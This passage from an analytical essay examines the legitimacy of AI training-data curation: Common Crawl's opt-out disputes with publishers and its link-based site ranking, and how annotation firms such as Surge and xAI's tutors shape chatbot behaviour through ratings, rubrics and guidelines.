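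It is hard to say who that public would be for a worldwide English corpus. Buchanan and Keohane found no global public capable of running international institutions democratically, and a nonprofit with a small staff is unlikely to create one. Speakers of a small language are easier to identify and more likely to depend on a single curator.

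## Consent and the Common Crawl archive

Publishers who object to AI training often appeal to consent by complaining that nobody asked them. To consent is to agree freely, knowing roughly what the agreement involves. Under an opt-in rule, a curator uses material only if its owner has said yes. Under an opt-out rule, the curator may use material unless the owner objects, so silence counts as agreement. Philosophers use the term "tacit consent" for agreement shown by silence or conduct.

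Silence can amount to consent. If the chair of a beekeeping club proposes moving the next meeting to Tuesday and asks for objections, the members who keep quiet have agreed, because they know what their silence will mean, can object freely, and can expect an objection to count. If the chair asks in a newsletter that never arrives, the chair can infer nothing from their silence.

Common Crawl is a good test of whether consent can make a curator legitimate. It collects web pages unless their publishers opt out, and it supplies much of the text that models learn from. Publishers have been arguing with it since 2023 about what happens when they refuse consent.

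### A public copy of the web

Gil Elbaz, who founded Common Crawl in 2007, had co-founded the company that developed AdSense, a program for placing advertisements on websites. Google bought the company in 2003, and Elbaz worked at Google until 2007. Baack quotes him as saying he left because he feared Google's data would make it a "monopoly of innovation". He meant Common Crawl to give researchers and small companies the kind of web data that only large search engines had. He has chaired it since it began, was almost its only funder for fifteen years, and is the only person to have been involved throughout.

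Common Crawl was not created to train AI, and for most of its history its users were mainly researchers in various fields. AI developers began using it in large numbers only after OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020. A site owner who noticed the crawler in 2014 and allowed it may have been glad to help linguists, but did not thereby agree to help train commercial chatbots, which hardly anyone could have foreseen.

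Common Crawl's staff treat minimal curation as a principle. The director told Baack that deleting hateful pages would spoil the archive for someone measuring hate speech in a country. The main exception is spam. Networks of junk pages can trap the crawler, and staff free it by hand. The director also opposed "ripping pages out of the internet" to change what a model does, and thought developers should make such choices when they use the data. An organisation with this outlook was likely to find removal requests unwelcome.

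Common Crawl has taken on a little more curation since Baack's interviews in 2023. Its blog describes a volunteer project that lists important websites in languages other than English, which the crawler then uses as starting points. The organisation has also added quality and subject labels from IBM to its data. Users can filter pages by these labels, but Common Crawl itself deletes nothing.

### How the crawler ranks sites

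An archive that deletes nothing still has to choose what to fetch. Common Crawl used to rely mostly on lists of addresses that other companies donated. As the donations dwindled it automated the choice, and since 2017 it has relied almost entirely on harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily someone can reach a site by following links from other sites. The harmonic centrality of a site v is:

H(v) = sum over all other sites u of 1 / d(u, v)

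Here d(u, v) is the smallest number of links that lead from u to v. A site that links directly to v adds 1 to v's score, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site three links away adds 1/3. A site with no chain of links to v adds nothing.

Suppose the whole web consists of a newspaper, a university, a national beekeeping association and a village beekeeping club. The newspaper links to the university and the association, and the university links only to the newspaper. The association and the club each link to the other three sites.

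| Site | From newspaper | From university | From association | From club | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| University | 1 | – | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Association | 1 | 1/2 | – | 1 | 2.5 |
| Club | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 | – | 1.83 |

The club ranks last because only the association links to it, and its own links to other sites don't raise its score. If the association dropped its link, the club would score zero and the other scores would stay the same.

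The gaps are far wider on the real web. Fifty sites in a minority language that all link to one another, but get no links from anyone else, score 49 each. A new site with a single incoming link, from a portal that a million other sites link to, scores at least 500,001, because it gets 1 point for the portal and half a point for each of the million sites. This is unfair to the fifty sites if they are a real community. But fifty spam sites that linked only to one another would also score 49, and Common Crawl's staff told Baack that they prefer harmonic centrality because it is better than similar measures at avoiding spam.

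Common Crawl gives each domain, meaning a registered web address, a score that applies to all its pages. The crawler is more likely to include domains with higher scores, and it collects more of their pages. It also prioritizes pages that are new or that it has not visited for a while, and it has a monthly quota. The director told Baack that a crawl ten times as large would contain more junk.

Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), who all work at Common Crawl, studied how far successive crawls return to the same domains in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*. If every domain were equally likely to be in a crawl and to disappear from the web, the overlap between two crawls would shrink towards zero as the time between them grew. The data better fit a model in which some domains appear in every crawl while the rest come and go. Common Crawl's blog post about the research, also titled *Measuring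 what the crawler sees*, puts this persistent core at roughly 40 percent of all domains. Paris and colleagues also point out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

Baack concludes that automated selection makes the crawler less likely to include "digitally marginalized communities". This follows from how the method works, though Baack did not measure how much is lost. The archive is also biased toward English because Common Crawl's servers are in the United States, and multilingual sites tend to send them the English version of a page.

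People in these communities may have the opposite complaint to the publishers', that the crawler has missed their sites. An opt-out rule does not help them because it gives owners no sure way to volunteer. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells owners who want to add a site that the archive is only a sample, and that a sitemap (a list of a site's pages) will help the crawler if it visits. Owners can at least look up their domain's harmonic centrality, a measure of how central it is in the web's network of links. This lookup has been open to anyone since March 2026, according to Common Crawl's *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026).

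### The dispute over removals

In July 2023 the New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove articles it had already collected, and that November a Times spokesperson said Common Crawl had complied. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders, began making similar requests in July 2024. In December Common Crawl's lawyer told the alliance that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed". Other publishers heard that removal was 50, then 70, then 80 percent complete.

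PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* recounts an investigation by Alex Reisner that The Atlantic published on 4 November 2025. Reisner found many articles in the archive from the Times, the Danish publishers and others that had asked for removal. The dates on the files suggested that nobody had altered their contents since at least 2016. Yet the search tool on Common Crawl's website showed "no captures" for the Times in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained its articles. Searches for more than 1,000 other domains gave the same kind of false result. At least one publisher had used the tool and concluded that its articles were gone.

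Reisner also found millions of articles that readers normally have to pay for. Many news sites send the full text to the reader's browser and then run code that hides it from people without a subscription. Common Crawl's crawler never runs that code, so it saves the whole article.

Common Crawl's executive director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), denying that the organisation had lied to publishers. He wrote that the crawler obeys robots.txt, does not log in to websites and does not evade access restrictions. The archive uses the standard WARC file format, and Skrenta said that staff cannot edit these files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the publisher's pages out of later crawls and makes the old ones inaccessible through its public search tools. He added that these tools were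 never meant to confirm removals for legal purposes, and that nobody had claimed removal was instant or complete.

In both accounts, old pages stay in the files after a publisher has asked for their removal. But Skrenta's account does not explain how half of the Danish material could have been removed from files that nobody can edit. The lawyer may have been counting entries in the search index. When Reisner asked where the percentages came from, Skrenta did not answer.

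The pages can probably be deleted, too. An archive can publish a new version of a file without them, although it must then rebuild its index, and researchers lose the exact record they were using. With petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), this would be slow and expensive. Skrenta also cited the archive's size and its small team, which explain slow removal more convincingly than the file format does. Even a thorough deletion would not remove the copies that others have made. According to PPC Land, users have downloaded datasets derived from Common Crawl tens of millions of times.

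Skrenta is right that the crawler takes only what a site's server sends to any visitor, and publishers could have blocked it. But a publisher that puts an article behind a paywall has shown fairly clearly that it doesn't want non-subscribers to read it, and its failure to block the crawler does not amount to consent.

The claim that Common Crawl meant to mislead anyone remains an allegation, since it depends on what its staff believed when they wrote to publishers. But consent does not depend on the staff's intentions. Owners who refuse and then wrongly believe their refusal has taken effect stop objecting, so their silence is no longer evidence of what they want.

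### The publishers' demands

In September 2025, before the investigation appeared, Common Crawl started a public registry of every legal opt-out request it received. Common Crawl (2025) explained that many users of the data did not know about these requests and that the registry would alert them.

Publishers did not think this was enough. *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026), a letter of 29 April from the American trade body News Media Alliance, reported that some of the group's members had been waiting more than two and a half years for removals. It complained that the registry was one of 27 links at the bottom of Common Crawl's home page and carried no instruction to users to avoid the listed sites. It also noted that Common Crawl's terms of use reserve the right to remove any content "at any time and for any reason", which fits poorly with the claim that removal is technically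 impossible. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported that 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, had opted out through the letter.

The alliance asked Common Crawl to delete publishers' pages on request, to display a clear warning on the registry, and to change its terms to prohibit any use of the archive for AI. The first two would make refusals more effective. The third goes well beyond consent, because it would also apply to the pages of site owners who don't mind AI training or welcome it.

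In June another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter, according to *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026). The group demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting and sharing its members' protected articles and delete those already in the archive. It argued that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", meaning that Common Crawl should have asked permission first. It also alleged that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed a removal but said much later that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it. The group's lawyers were considering whether such statements amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

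No post on Common Crawl's blog that summer announced the deletion of old pages. Its website now calls the registry an "Opt-Out Ledger", and by June a single entry from the News Media Alliance covered more than 900 news sites. Meanwhile, publishers have begun to sue other suppliers of web data. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that the New York Times and a group of regional newspapers have accused Brave Software, which makes a browser and a search engine, of selling scraped news to AI developers. Common Crawl, by contrast, gives its archive away.

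### What opt-out signals can do

Website owners can block Common Crawl by adding two lines to their robots.txt file. One names its crawler, CCBot, and the other bars it from the whole site. This is free and takes a minute. Common Crawl says it complies and rechecks the file "periodically", and the News Media Alliance has asked it to explain what that word means.

A robots.txt file is only a request, which a crawler can ignore, and it has no effect on pages already collected. Only whoever runs the site can set it, so a poet who posts on someone else's platform cannot use it. A site's file also does not protect copies posted elsewhere, such as a beekeeping club's advice reposted by a national association. And because CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, collects pages for everybody, a site owner who wants to help historians but not chatbot makers has to accept both or refuse both.

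Developers can apply a site owner's refusal to pages collected before the owner refused, as Apertus's developers did when they filtered existing corpora. Common Crawl makes this easier by publishing the robots.txt files it collects with each crawl, so a developer can check what an owner had asked for at the time.

Network companies can block crawlers instead of just asking them to stay away. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can turn a crawler away before it reaches the site. In July 2025 it began letting owners choose whether to admit, charge or block each AI crawler, and it counts CCBot among them. Such barriers work best against crawlers that identify themselves, so they may do the most harm to the best-behaved ones. CCBot, for example, gives its name and uses published network addresses, which makes it much easier to stop than a crawler disguised as an ordinary visitor.

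Other archives are losing access too. Some publishers now block the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages, because they fear that AI developers will take articles from its copies. Readers who have no part in training models then lose a record of what those publishers wrote.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, a volunteer body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on how sites can express preferences about AI. A shared vocabulary would let site owners allow some uses and refuse others, which robots.txt handles badly. Tobitt reports that Skrenta has said Common Crawl is contributing to this work. A clearer signal would still be a request, and it would help with archived pages only if it stayed attached to them when somebody copied them.

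A website's signals do not always express a decision by its owner. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 llms.txt files, which websites publish for language models to read, and found that a plugin had produced two thirds of them. Many of those sites' owners may not know the file exists. A site can also refuse crawlers without its owner deciding to, when a hosting company or a piece of software blocks them by default.

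Refusing may also make a site harder to find. Common Crawl's *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (2026) announces a guide for people who want their sites to appear in chatbots' answers, and describes inclusion in training data as behaving "like a ranking factor". An earlier Common Crawl blog post warned that many sites were unknowingly shutting themselves out of AI search by blocking CCBot. Common Crawl has an interest in persuading sites to stay, so these posts are weak evidence that blocking does much harm. But if they are right, a small business that depends on being found is less free to refuse than a famous newspaper.

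### What remains when publishers leave

beSpacific's *Who blocks OpenAI, Google AI and Common Crawl?* cites a count by the journalist Ben Welsh, made when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, which found that 546 of 1,149 news publishers had opted out of at least one of the three. By late 2025, PPC Land reports, Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, had become the one most often blocked by the 1,000 most popular websites.

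These refusals change the balance of the archive as well as its size. Suppose a collection has 1,000 pages on current affairs, 400 from established newspapers and 600 from other sources. If it loses half of the newspaper pages and 5 percent of the others, the newspapers' share falls from 40 percent to 26 percent (200 of 770 pages). If state-run outlets stay, their share rises even if they publish nothing new. This is a particular worry in languages where they already supply much of the text.

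The experiments on removing whole sources suggest that the effect of a removal on a finished model depends on what other sources cover. Besides national news, the News Media Alliance's list includes Verywell Health, Investopedia, Allrecipes and small-town newspapers such as the Yazoo Herald in Mississippi. Plenty of other websites have recipes, but few are likely to report on Yazoo City's council, and a general test of knowledge would not show that those reports were missing.

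Pages already in the archive reduce these effects for now. If Common Crawl did everything the publishers ask, the archive would lose their past articles as well as future ones, and the effects would be larger. That doesn't justify ignoring a refusal, since nobody is obliged to provide free articles to balance a model's training data, but one owner's choice does affect people who had no part in it.

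### Whose agreement counts

An opt-in rule would deal with many of the publishers' complaints. But the November 2026 crawl covered 34.2 million registered domains, and asking permission for each would take one person about 285 years of full-time work at one minute per domain. Many owners would never reply, and those who did would mostly be organisations with staff to handle such requests. Smaller opt-in corpora exist, such as the Common Pile, which relies largely on open licences, through which authors give permission in advance.

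Even permission from every site owner would settle only whether Common Crawl may copy the pages. Owners often cannot consent on behalf of the people who wrote the pages, such as forum members, or the people the pages describe. A local newspaper, for example, can license its court reports without the consent of the defendants in those cases.

Website owners have even less standing to consent on behalf of people affected by what a model learns. Suppose the companies that sell mite treatments all allow crawlers, and the independent beekeeping clubs all block them. A beekeeper who asks a chatbot about mites may then get advice that favours the companies' products. The crawler followed every owner's instructions, but the beekeeper, who has no website, had no say in what it collected.

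The beekeeper's choice to use the chatbot may not count as consent, because she probably doesn't know what the model learned from, and people cannot always avoid a model by choosing another.

Requiring consent from everyone affected would not work either, because any one of them could veto the whole corpus. It would also let people erase facts that others need. A company with a record of pollution might want old reports about it removed, and Skrenta reasonably defends the archive as a shared historical record that makes it possible to hold people to account. Libraries keep old newspapers without asking permission from everyone named in them. Common Crawl could respect both interests by keeping such pages available to researchers who study the past but leaving them out of its bulk downloads. It would then have to decide who counts as a researcher.

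An owner's consent can justify copying that owner's pages, but not the make-up of a shared corpus, because no owner can decide that for everyone else. Common Crawl therefore has to justify its choice of sites on other grounds, such as good reasons and fair procedure. Baack recommends that Common Crawl explain its collection decisions more prominently, document the biases in its crawls, and create formal ways to request changes.

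Baack also suggests that Common Crawl's terms of use could require developers to say when they have used the archive. This would help publishers find out which models were trained on pages they had tried to withdraw, though it would not give anyone a veto. Skrenta told Reisner that he had read the suggestion and did not plan to adopt it, because policing users was not Common Crawl's job: "We're just a bunch of dusty bookshelves." Common Crawl might struggle to enforce such a rule against companies that keep their data secret. But developers who already publish their sources could comply with almost no effort, and the others would have to break an explicit condition to hide their use of the archive.

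## Delegated judgement in annotation firms

Annotation firms can justify their decisions on the grounds that a developer hired them to make those decisions. Common Crawl can't offer this justification, because no customer tells it which sites to collect. The justification appeals to delegation, in which someone entitled to decide a matter has someone else decide it on their behalf. Delegation in annotation usually has several steps. The developer sets an aim, such as helpful answers without dangerous advice. The firm turns the aim into guidelines, and contractors apply the guidelines to one answer after another.

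People can delegate a decision without knowing how it turns out. If a national beekeeping association asks a village club to judge its honey show, the association need not know which jar won. But if the club disqualifies all heather honey without telling the association, it can't claim the association's authority for the ban unless the association adopts it afterwards, because the club was asked only to pick winners. Similarly, a developer need not see every rating, but it has to know what kinds of decision it has delegated and be able to inspect and reverse them. It also can't delegate authority it never had. A company may choose its chatbot's tone because the product is its own, but if it has no standing to settle a moral dispute for the public, neither do its contractors.

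How much a developer should defer to its annotators depends on what their ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement by answering as the designers would, and the designers can then overrule them freely. They may supply evidence about something the designers don't know, such as medicine or what a community finds offensive. Or they may have authority of their own, like a small legislature. Coyne thinks this last role requires a random or representative group, and probably a developer that has agreed to be bound by its decisions. Contractors whom a firm picks for their skill don't meet these conditions, so the firm's claim has to depend on their extending the designers' judgement or supplying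 evidence.

Two projects from 2022 show the difference. OpenAI wrote that it was aligning its model to its own researchers' preferences. The researchers wrote the instructions, settled hard cases in a shared chat room, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't select them by agreement. Coyne classes OpenAI's project as extension and Anthropic's as evidence, but finds that neither company was quite consistent. OpenAI also asked applicants how well they could recognise speech that is sensitive for different groups, a skill that matters more when annotators supply evidence. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its workers in a chat channel, which made their judgements less independent.

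### How a rating becomes behaviour

In the standard method, the developer uses annotators' choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, set out the usual formula, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B:

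P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the annotators' choices as closely as possible. Only the gap between the scores matters, and rearranging the formula gives its size:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose a user asks how to treat a hive for mites. Answer A gives a dose, and answer B tells the user to ask a bee inspector. If 70 percent of annotators prefer A, the gap between the two answers' reward scores is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The firm then adds a guideline that chatbots should refer questions about doses to an expert, and the share who prefer A falls to 40 percent. The gap becomes ln(0.4 / 0.6), or about −0.41. Training now favours B because of the guideline, without any new evidence about how to treat mites.

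The developer next trains the chatbot to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If this training worked perfectly, it would change the odds of the chatbot writing A instead of B as follows, where β is the strength of the penalty:

new odds = old odds × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

The table shows how often the chatbot would choose A over B afterwards, assuming it was equally likely to write either answer beforehand.

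| Penalty (β) | 70% of annotators prefer A | 40% of annotators prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 31% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 2% |

In theory, training with a weak penalty turns a modest majority among annotators into near certainty in the chatbot. Real training stops well short of this but still amplifies the majority's preference. The reward model also scores answers that no annotator has seen, so a rule about doses for bees could affect what the chatbot tells people about medicine for dogs.

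The formula assumes that every answer has a single underlying quality, which annotators detect with some error. It treats a 70–30 split the same way whether the annotators are divided over a moral question or each of them is unsure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes pick an answer only because the task demands one, and that the field has no tools yet to distinguish these responses from settled opinions. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, the researchers did some of the annotation themselves and repeatedly found pairs of answers that even trained annotators could not confidently rank.

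Guidelines can't remove this uncertainty, because the principles behind them conflict. For example, an answer about tiredness may not be able to be accurate, send the user to a doctor and calm them down all at once. Buyl and colleagues call the latitude this gives annotators "alignment discretion" and compare it with the discretion of judges. Courts develop their interpretations slowly, case by case, which gives others time to review and correct them. An annotator's click, however, records no reason, and a deployed model can repeat its effect in millions of conversations.

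Buyl and colleagues studied two public sets of safety ratings and found that annotators had extensive discretion and often used it arbitrarily. Reward models could learn to imitate the annotators' priorities closely, but chatbots trained with those models did not necessarily do so. When a chatbot's priorities differ from the annotators', they may not be the priorities of anyone involved in making it.

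### Who the annotators are and what they read

Annotators' backgrounds affect their ratings. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on gender-related topics for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. People who rated the same answer gave it different marks in 85 percent of cases. After adjustment for other characteristics, men rated answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent higher for emotional awareness than white participants did.

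These differences carried over into models. The team fine-tuned seven models of between one and 14 billion parameters on ratings from different groups, and used another model to score their output. Models trained on women's ratings wrote slightly less toxic text than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on the study's scale. But people within each group also disagreed a good deal, so a firm could not represent women's views by hiring a few women.

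How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, and averaging the ratings for each answer reduced it by 0.229. Majority voting reduced it by only 0.158, and using only unanimous ratings reduced it by 0.039. Keeping every rating also gives a model more examples to learn from, which may explain part of its advantage. That can't explain why averaging beat majority voting, since both give at most one rating per answer. A majority vote discards the fact that a third of the raters found an answer offensive, or that one of them found it extremely offensive. An engineer at a firm can choose how to combine ratings without thinking of it as a decision about whose opinion counts.

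The design of the task also changes the labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) randomly assigned annotators to five versions of a task for identifying hate speech and offensive language. The share of text labelled hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions, and models trained on the five sets of labels made different predictions. Because the assignment was random, these differences probably came from the task design rather than the annotators' backgrounds.

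A firm that notices disagreement among its annotators has to work out the cause. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates mistakes, unclear rules and differences in values. Better training can reduce mistakes, and better wording can clarify a rule, but a difference in values calls for a discussion of whose view the model should reflect. These categories overlap. For example, a ban on "offensive language" doesn't tell annotators what to do when a history lesson quotes a slur. Whoever adds a sentence to settle this is clarifying the rule, but is also deciding whether education outweighs offence. A firm may therefore take a position on a moral question while its managers believe they are fixing a badly written instruction, and the developer may not know the question came up.

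### Rubrics and AI raters

By 2026, much of this work had moved from choosing between answers to writing rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer should contain. An AI model, called the judge, checks each answer against the list, and the result serves as the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that training on such lists in medicine and science worked significantly better than having a judge give each answer a simple overall rating. The lists can be short. In an experiment described in *Autorubric* (2026), experts had curated an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria for each of 402 requests, and the AI judge cost about $12 for the whole training run.

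In a simple version, the reward is the points for the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total available. Suppose a rubric for the question about mites gives 5 points for a correct dose, 3 for a warning about residues in honey and 2 for referring the user to an inspector. An answer with the dose and the warning scores 0.8, and one with the warning and the referral scores 0.5. If the rubric's author swaps the 5 and the 2, the two answers swap scores. One person can make that change in a few seconds, whereas with pairwise ratings 30 percent of the annotators had to change their minds to reverse the preference.

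Smaller technical settings can also change what a model learns to value. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), which describes an AI research agent, explains that judges and human experts often disagreed about when an answer "partially satisfied" a criterion. For desirable qualities, the developers therefore counted partial success as failure. This made the training signal cleaner, but an honest, incomplete answer can score no higher than one that ignores the point.

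Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model with five different AI judges and found that the choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in test scores. They got better results by combining judges, giving more weight to confident ones, and leaving out answers on which the judges disagreed strongly. Leaving out disputed answers is sensible for science questions, which usually have a right answer, but on contested moral questions it would remove the cases where people most need to know who decided.

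AI raters may judge text much as people do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used 13 language models and three human coders to repeat the text labelling from 14 political science papers. Recent models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with one another, and both had trouble with the same texts. Clearer instructions reduced disagreement among people and among the more capable models. If this holds for judging chatbot answers, replacing contractors with an AI judge gives more of the power to whoever writes the instructions.

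That could be good for delegation, because someone at the developer can read a list of seven criteria but not the reasons behind 100,000 clicks. However, the judge model brings its own assumptions. Coyne points out that when a model applies principles written by designers, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, it interprets them using what it learned in pretraining. Some of the judgement that contractors used to exercise may therefore pass to the people who curated the judge model's training corpus.

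Machines have also begun to write the rubrics. *Rubricon* (2026) describes training a model on machine-written criteria for 1,204 health questions and testing it on 500 others with expert-written criteria. If developers adopt this division of labour, experts may not discover a criterion they disagree with until after the model has learned it.

### The list of approved websites

On 23 July 2025 Charles Rollet of Business Insider reported on a spreadsheet that Surge AI, an annotation firm, had left open to anyone with the link. beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used* quotes the report at length. The spreadsheet listed the websites contractors should use or avoid while fine-tuning Anthropic's models. According to other documents from the project, the work was meant to make the AI sound more human, avoid "offensive" statements and cite documents more accurately.

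The list of permitted sites had more than 120 entries. According to Business Insider, quoted by Price (2025) in *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used*, they included Bloomberg, the New England Journal of Medicine, the US National Archives and ten American universities, among them Harvard and Yale. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* counts more than 50 barred sites, including the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, Reddit, Stanford University and the academic publisher Wiley.

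Nobody has explained the choices publicly. Reliability can't be the whole reason, since few people would trust Harvard's website and distrust Stanford's. Tom's Guide thinks copyright is the most likely explanation and notes that Reddit had sued Anthropic over its data. But many permitted sites also restrict the use of their content. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and the financial research company Morningstar, all on the permitted list, told Business Insider that they had no agreement allowing Anthropic to train on their data. If Surge was trying to limit legal risk, it was making a legal judgement that Anthropic, its customer, might have to defend in court.

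Anthropic told Business Insider that a vendor had created the spreadsheet "without our involvement". It said it had not known about the spreadsheet until that day and could not confirm what was in it. Surge declined to say who had made the spreadsheet, and it locked the files.

Whether Surge had Anthropic's authority for its list of sources depends on what Anthropic had asked for, which neither company has made public. If Anthropic had told Surge to use reputable sources and avoid publishers with legal complaints, Surge only decided which publishers met those criteria. If Anthropic had asked only for better citations, Surge set the criteria itself, and so decided which publishers' work would serve as examples for a widely used assistant. Anthropic could have adopted the list after learning of it, but its statement that it couldn't confirm the contents did not amount to adopting it.

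Surge might instead defend the list on grounds of expertise. That would be a reasonable defence of preferring a medical journal to a forum on medical questions, and Coyne recommends treating annotators as a source of evidence on such factual matters. It doesn't justify barring the newspapers unless Surge can say what was wrong with them as sources.

The list's effect on Claude was probably limited. It applied to contractors' work on fine-tuning and did not remove anything from the pretraining corpus. Nobody has published a test of whether it changed which sources Claude cites. A vendor also makes thousands of decisions, and a customer that approved each one would gain little from hiring the vendor.

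But Anthropic could have known about this decision without approving every one. A contract can require a vendor to hand over its guidelines along with the data, and a developer can read those that exclude sources or deal with contested subjects. Anthropic also chose the vendor and sells the resulting model, so it remains responsible to the people who use it, whether or not it knew about the list. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a developer presents its annotators as independent while keeping control, so that blame for harm seems to shift to them. A developer that doesn't ask what its vendor has decided can shift blame in much the same way, even if nobody intends it.

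### Surge's safety guidelines and xAI's principles

A week earlier, Sam Blum had reported in Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) that another Surge document was open to the public. The 83-page "Updated Safety Guidance" gave contractors rules on what chatbots may and may not say. It prohibited all medical advice and instructed reviewers to have the chatbot send users to a professional. A chatbot should refuse to explain how to break into an office building, but could describe in general terms how people do it. It should refuse to write an essay accusing gay people of pushing an agenda, but could tell an inoffensive joke about them. Contractors were to mark claims about AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety".

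Many people would accept most of these rules, but they are value judgements, not technical details. The ban on medical advice protects people from bad answers, but it also withholds good answers from people who can't afford a doctor. The rule on AI takeover excludes a disputed question from the subject of safety. Thomas le Bonniec, a researcher on digital labour, told Inc. that it reflected a "techno-solutionist" way of thinking.

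Surge replied that the document was "several years old" and purely for internal research. The document listed its last update as 16 July 2024, a year before Inc.'s report. Both could be true if Surge wrote it earlier and kept revising it. The claim about internal research is harder to assess, but if it is true, the guidelines may never have affected a customer's model and are evidence only of how one firm writes such rules. Surge's customers include Google and OpenAI, but Inc.'s report does not show that the guidelines affected either company's models.

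Scale AI, one of Surge's main competitors, had also left sensitive training documents open to the public earlier in 2025, and restricted access after Business Insider reported it. The public learned about both firms' instructions through careless file-sharing. Locking the files protects customers' secrets, but it also leaves outsiders no way to find out what the firms decide unless the law makes developers disclose their suppliers and instructions.

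xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote its own instructions. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, from February 2025, draws on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. xAI calls its annotators "tutors". A training document told them to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in the answers of Grok, the company's chatbot. It listed ten principles, including "be unbiased" and "do not moralize, preach, or judge", and gave sample answers with ratings.

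The samples are more informative than the principles. When asked whether it is possible to be racist against white people, Grok had said yes and then added that racism is often systemic. The document rated this a violation, because the answer should have stayed "a hard yes". When asked what the American government was doing about the "border crisis", Grok had listed several policies. This was also rated a violation, because it left out the government's critics. xAI might reply that the first question called for a yes or no and the second didn't. But a tutor who had read only the words "be unbiased" could hardly have predicted that Grok would be faulted for adding context to one answer and for omitting it from the other.

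Four workers told Business Insider that the training seemed to heavily favour right-wing beliefs, while another, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, called it "very normal work". xAI did not respond to requests for comment. CBS News describes a similar general practice, in which developers write manuals of their preferred ethical stances and human reviewers or AI systems use them to judge answers.

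xAI wrote the standard and its tutors extended it, so there is little doubt about who is responsible for the result. Coyne counts this as an advantage of the extension model. Clear responsibility doesn't give xAI the standing to settle political disputes for its users, however, and Coyne argues that such questions call for binding input from the wider community. The instruction to be unbiased also creates the kind of confusion Coyne warns about, because it implies an independent standard while the worked examples teach xAI's own. OpenAI avoided some of this confusion in 2022 by saying openly that its model reflected its researchers' preferences.

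### Whether annotators can object

Annotators who apply a guideline all day are the most likely to notice if it is bad. An annotator who keeps having to mark down accurate answers about medicines has seen a problem that the developer may not know about. For delegation to work, knowledge of such problems has to reach the developer.

Quality control can interfere with annotators' use of their own judgement. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats the developer as an employer who can't directly see how carefully an annotator works. There is often no true label to check against, because people may legitimately prefer different answers, and the finished model's performance reveals little about any one person's effort. A firm can compare annotators with one another or with answers its managers have marked. In either comparison, an annotator who departs from a guideline on principle looks the same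 as one who isn't paying attention.

The wording of guidelines can also encourage contractors to doubt some judgements more than others. According to Surge's document, contractors who marked an answer unsafe but personally thought it fine "may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it", so their own opinion counted as a reason to permit more. The passage that Inc. quotes gives no matching advice to contractors who think the rules permit too much.

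Employment terms affect how risky it is to speak up. In May 2025 the Los Angeles Times reported a lawsuit accusing Surge of misclassifying its annotators as independent contractors, which would deny them employees' benefits. The Wikipedia article *Surge AI* also reports complaints that the firm's DataAnnotation platform cancelled accounts without explanation. Neither source mentions an allegation that Surge punished anyone for questioning a guideline, but people who can lose their work without being told why have good reason to keep quiet. Working directly for the developer may not be much safer. The xAI workers asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals, and one believed the training process was designed to filter out people with left-leaning views.

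A simple improvement would be to let annotators apply a rule and record an objection to it separately, so that disagreeing doesn't lower their accuracy scores. This would also suit the extension model, in which annotators are supposed to follow the developer's view but the developer needs to know its consequences. The former journalist who wrote rubrics through Mercor never learned which company the developer was, and so could not have sent it such an objection.

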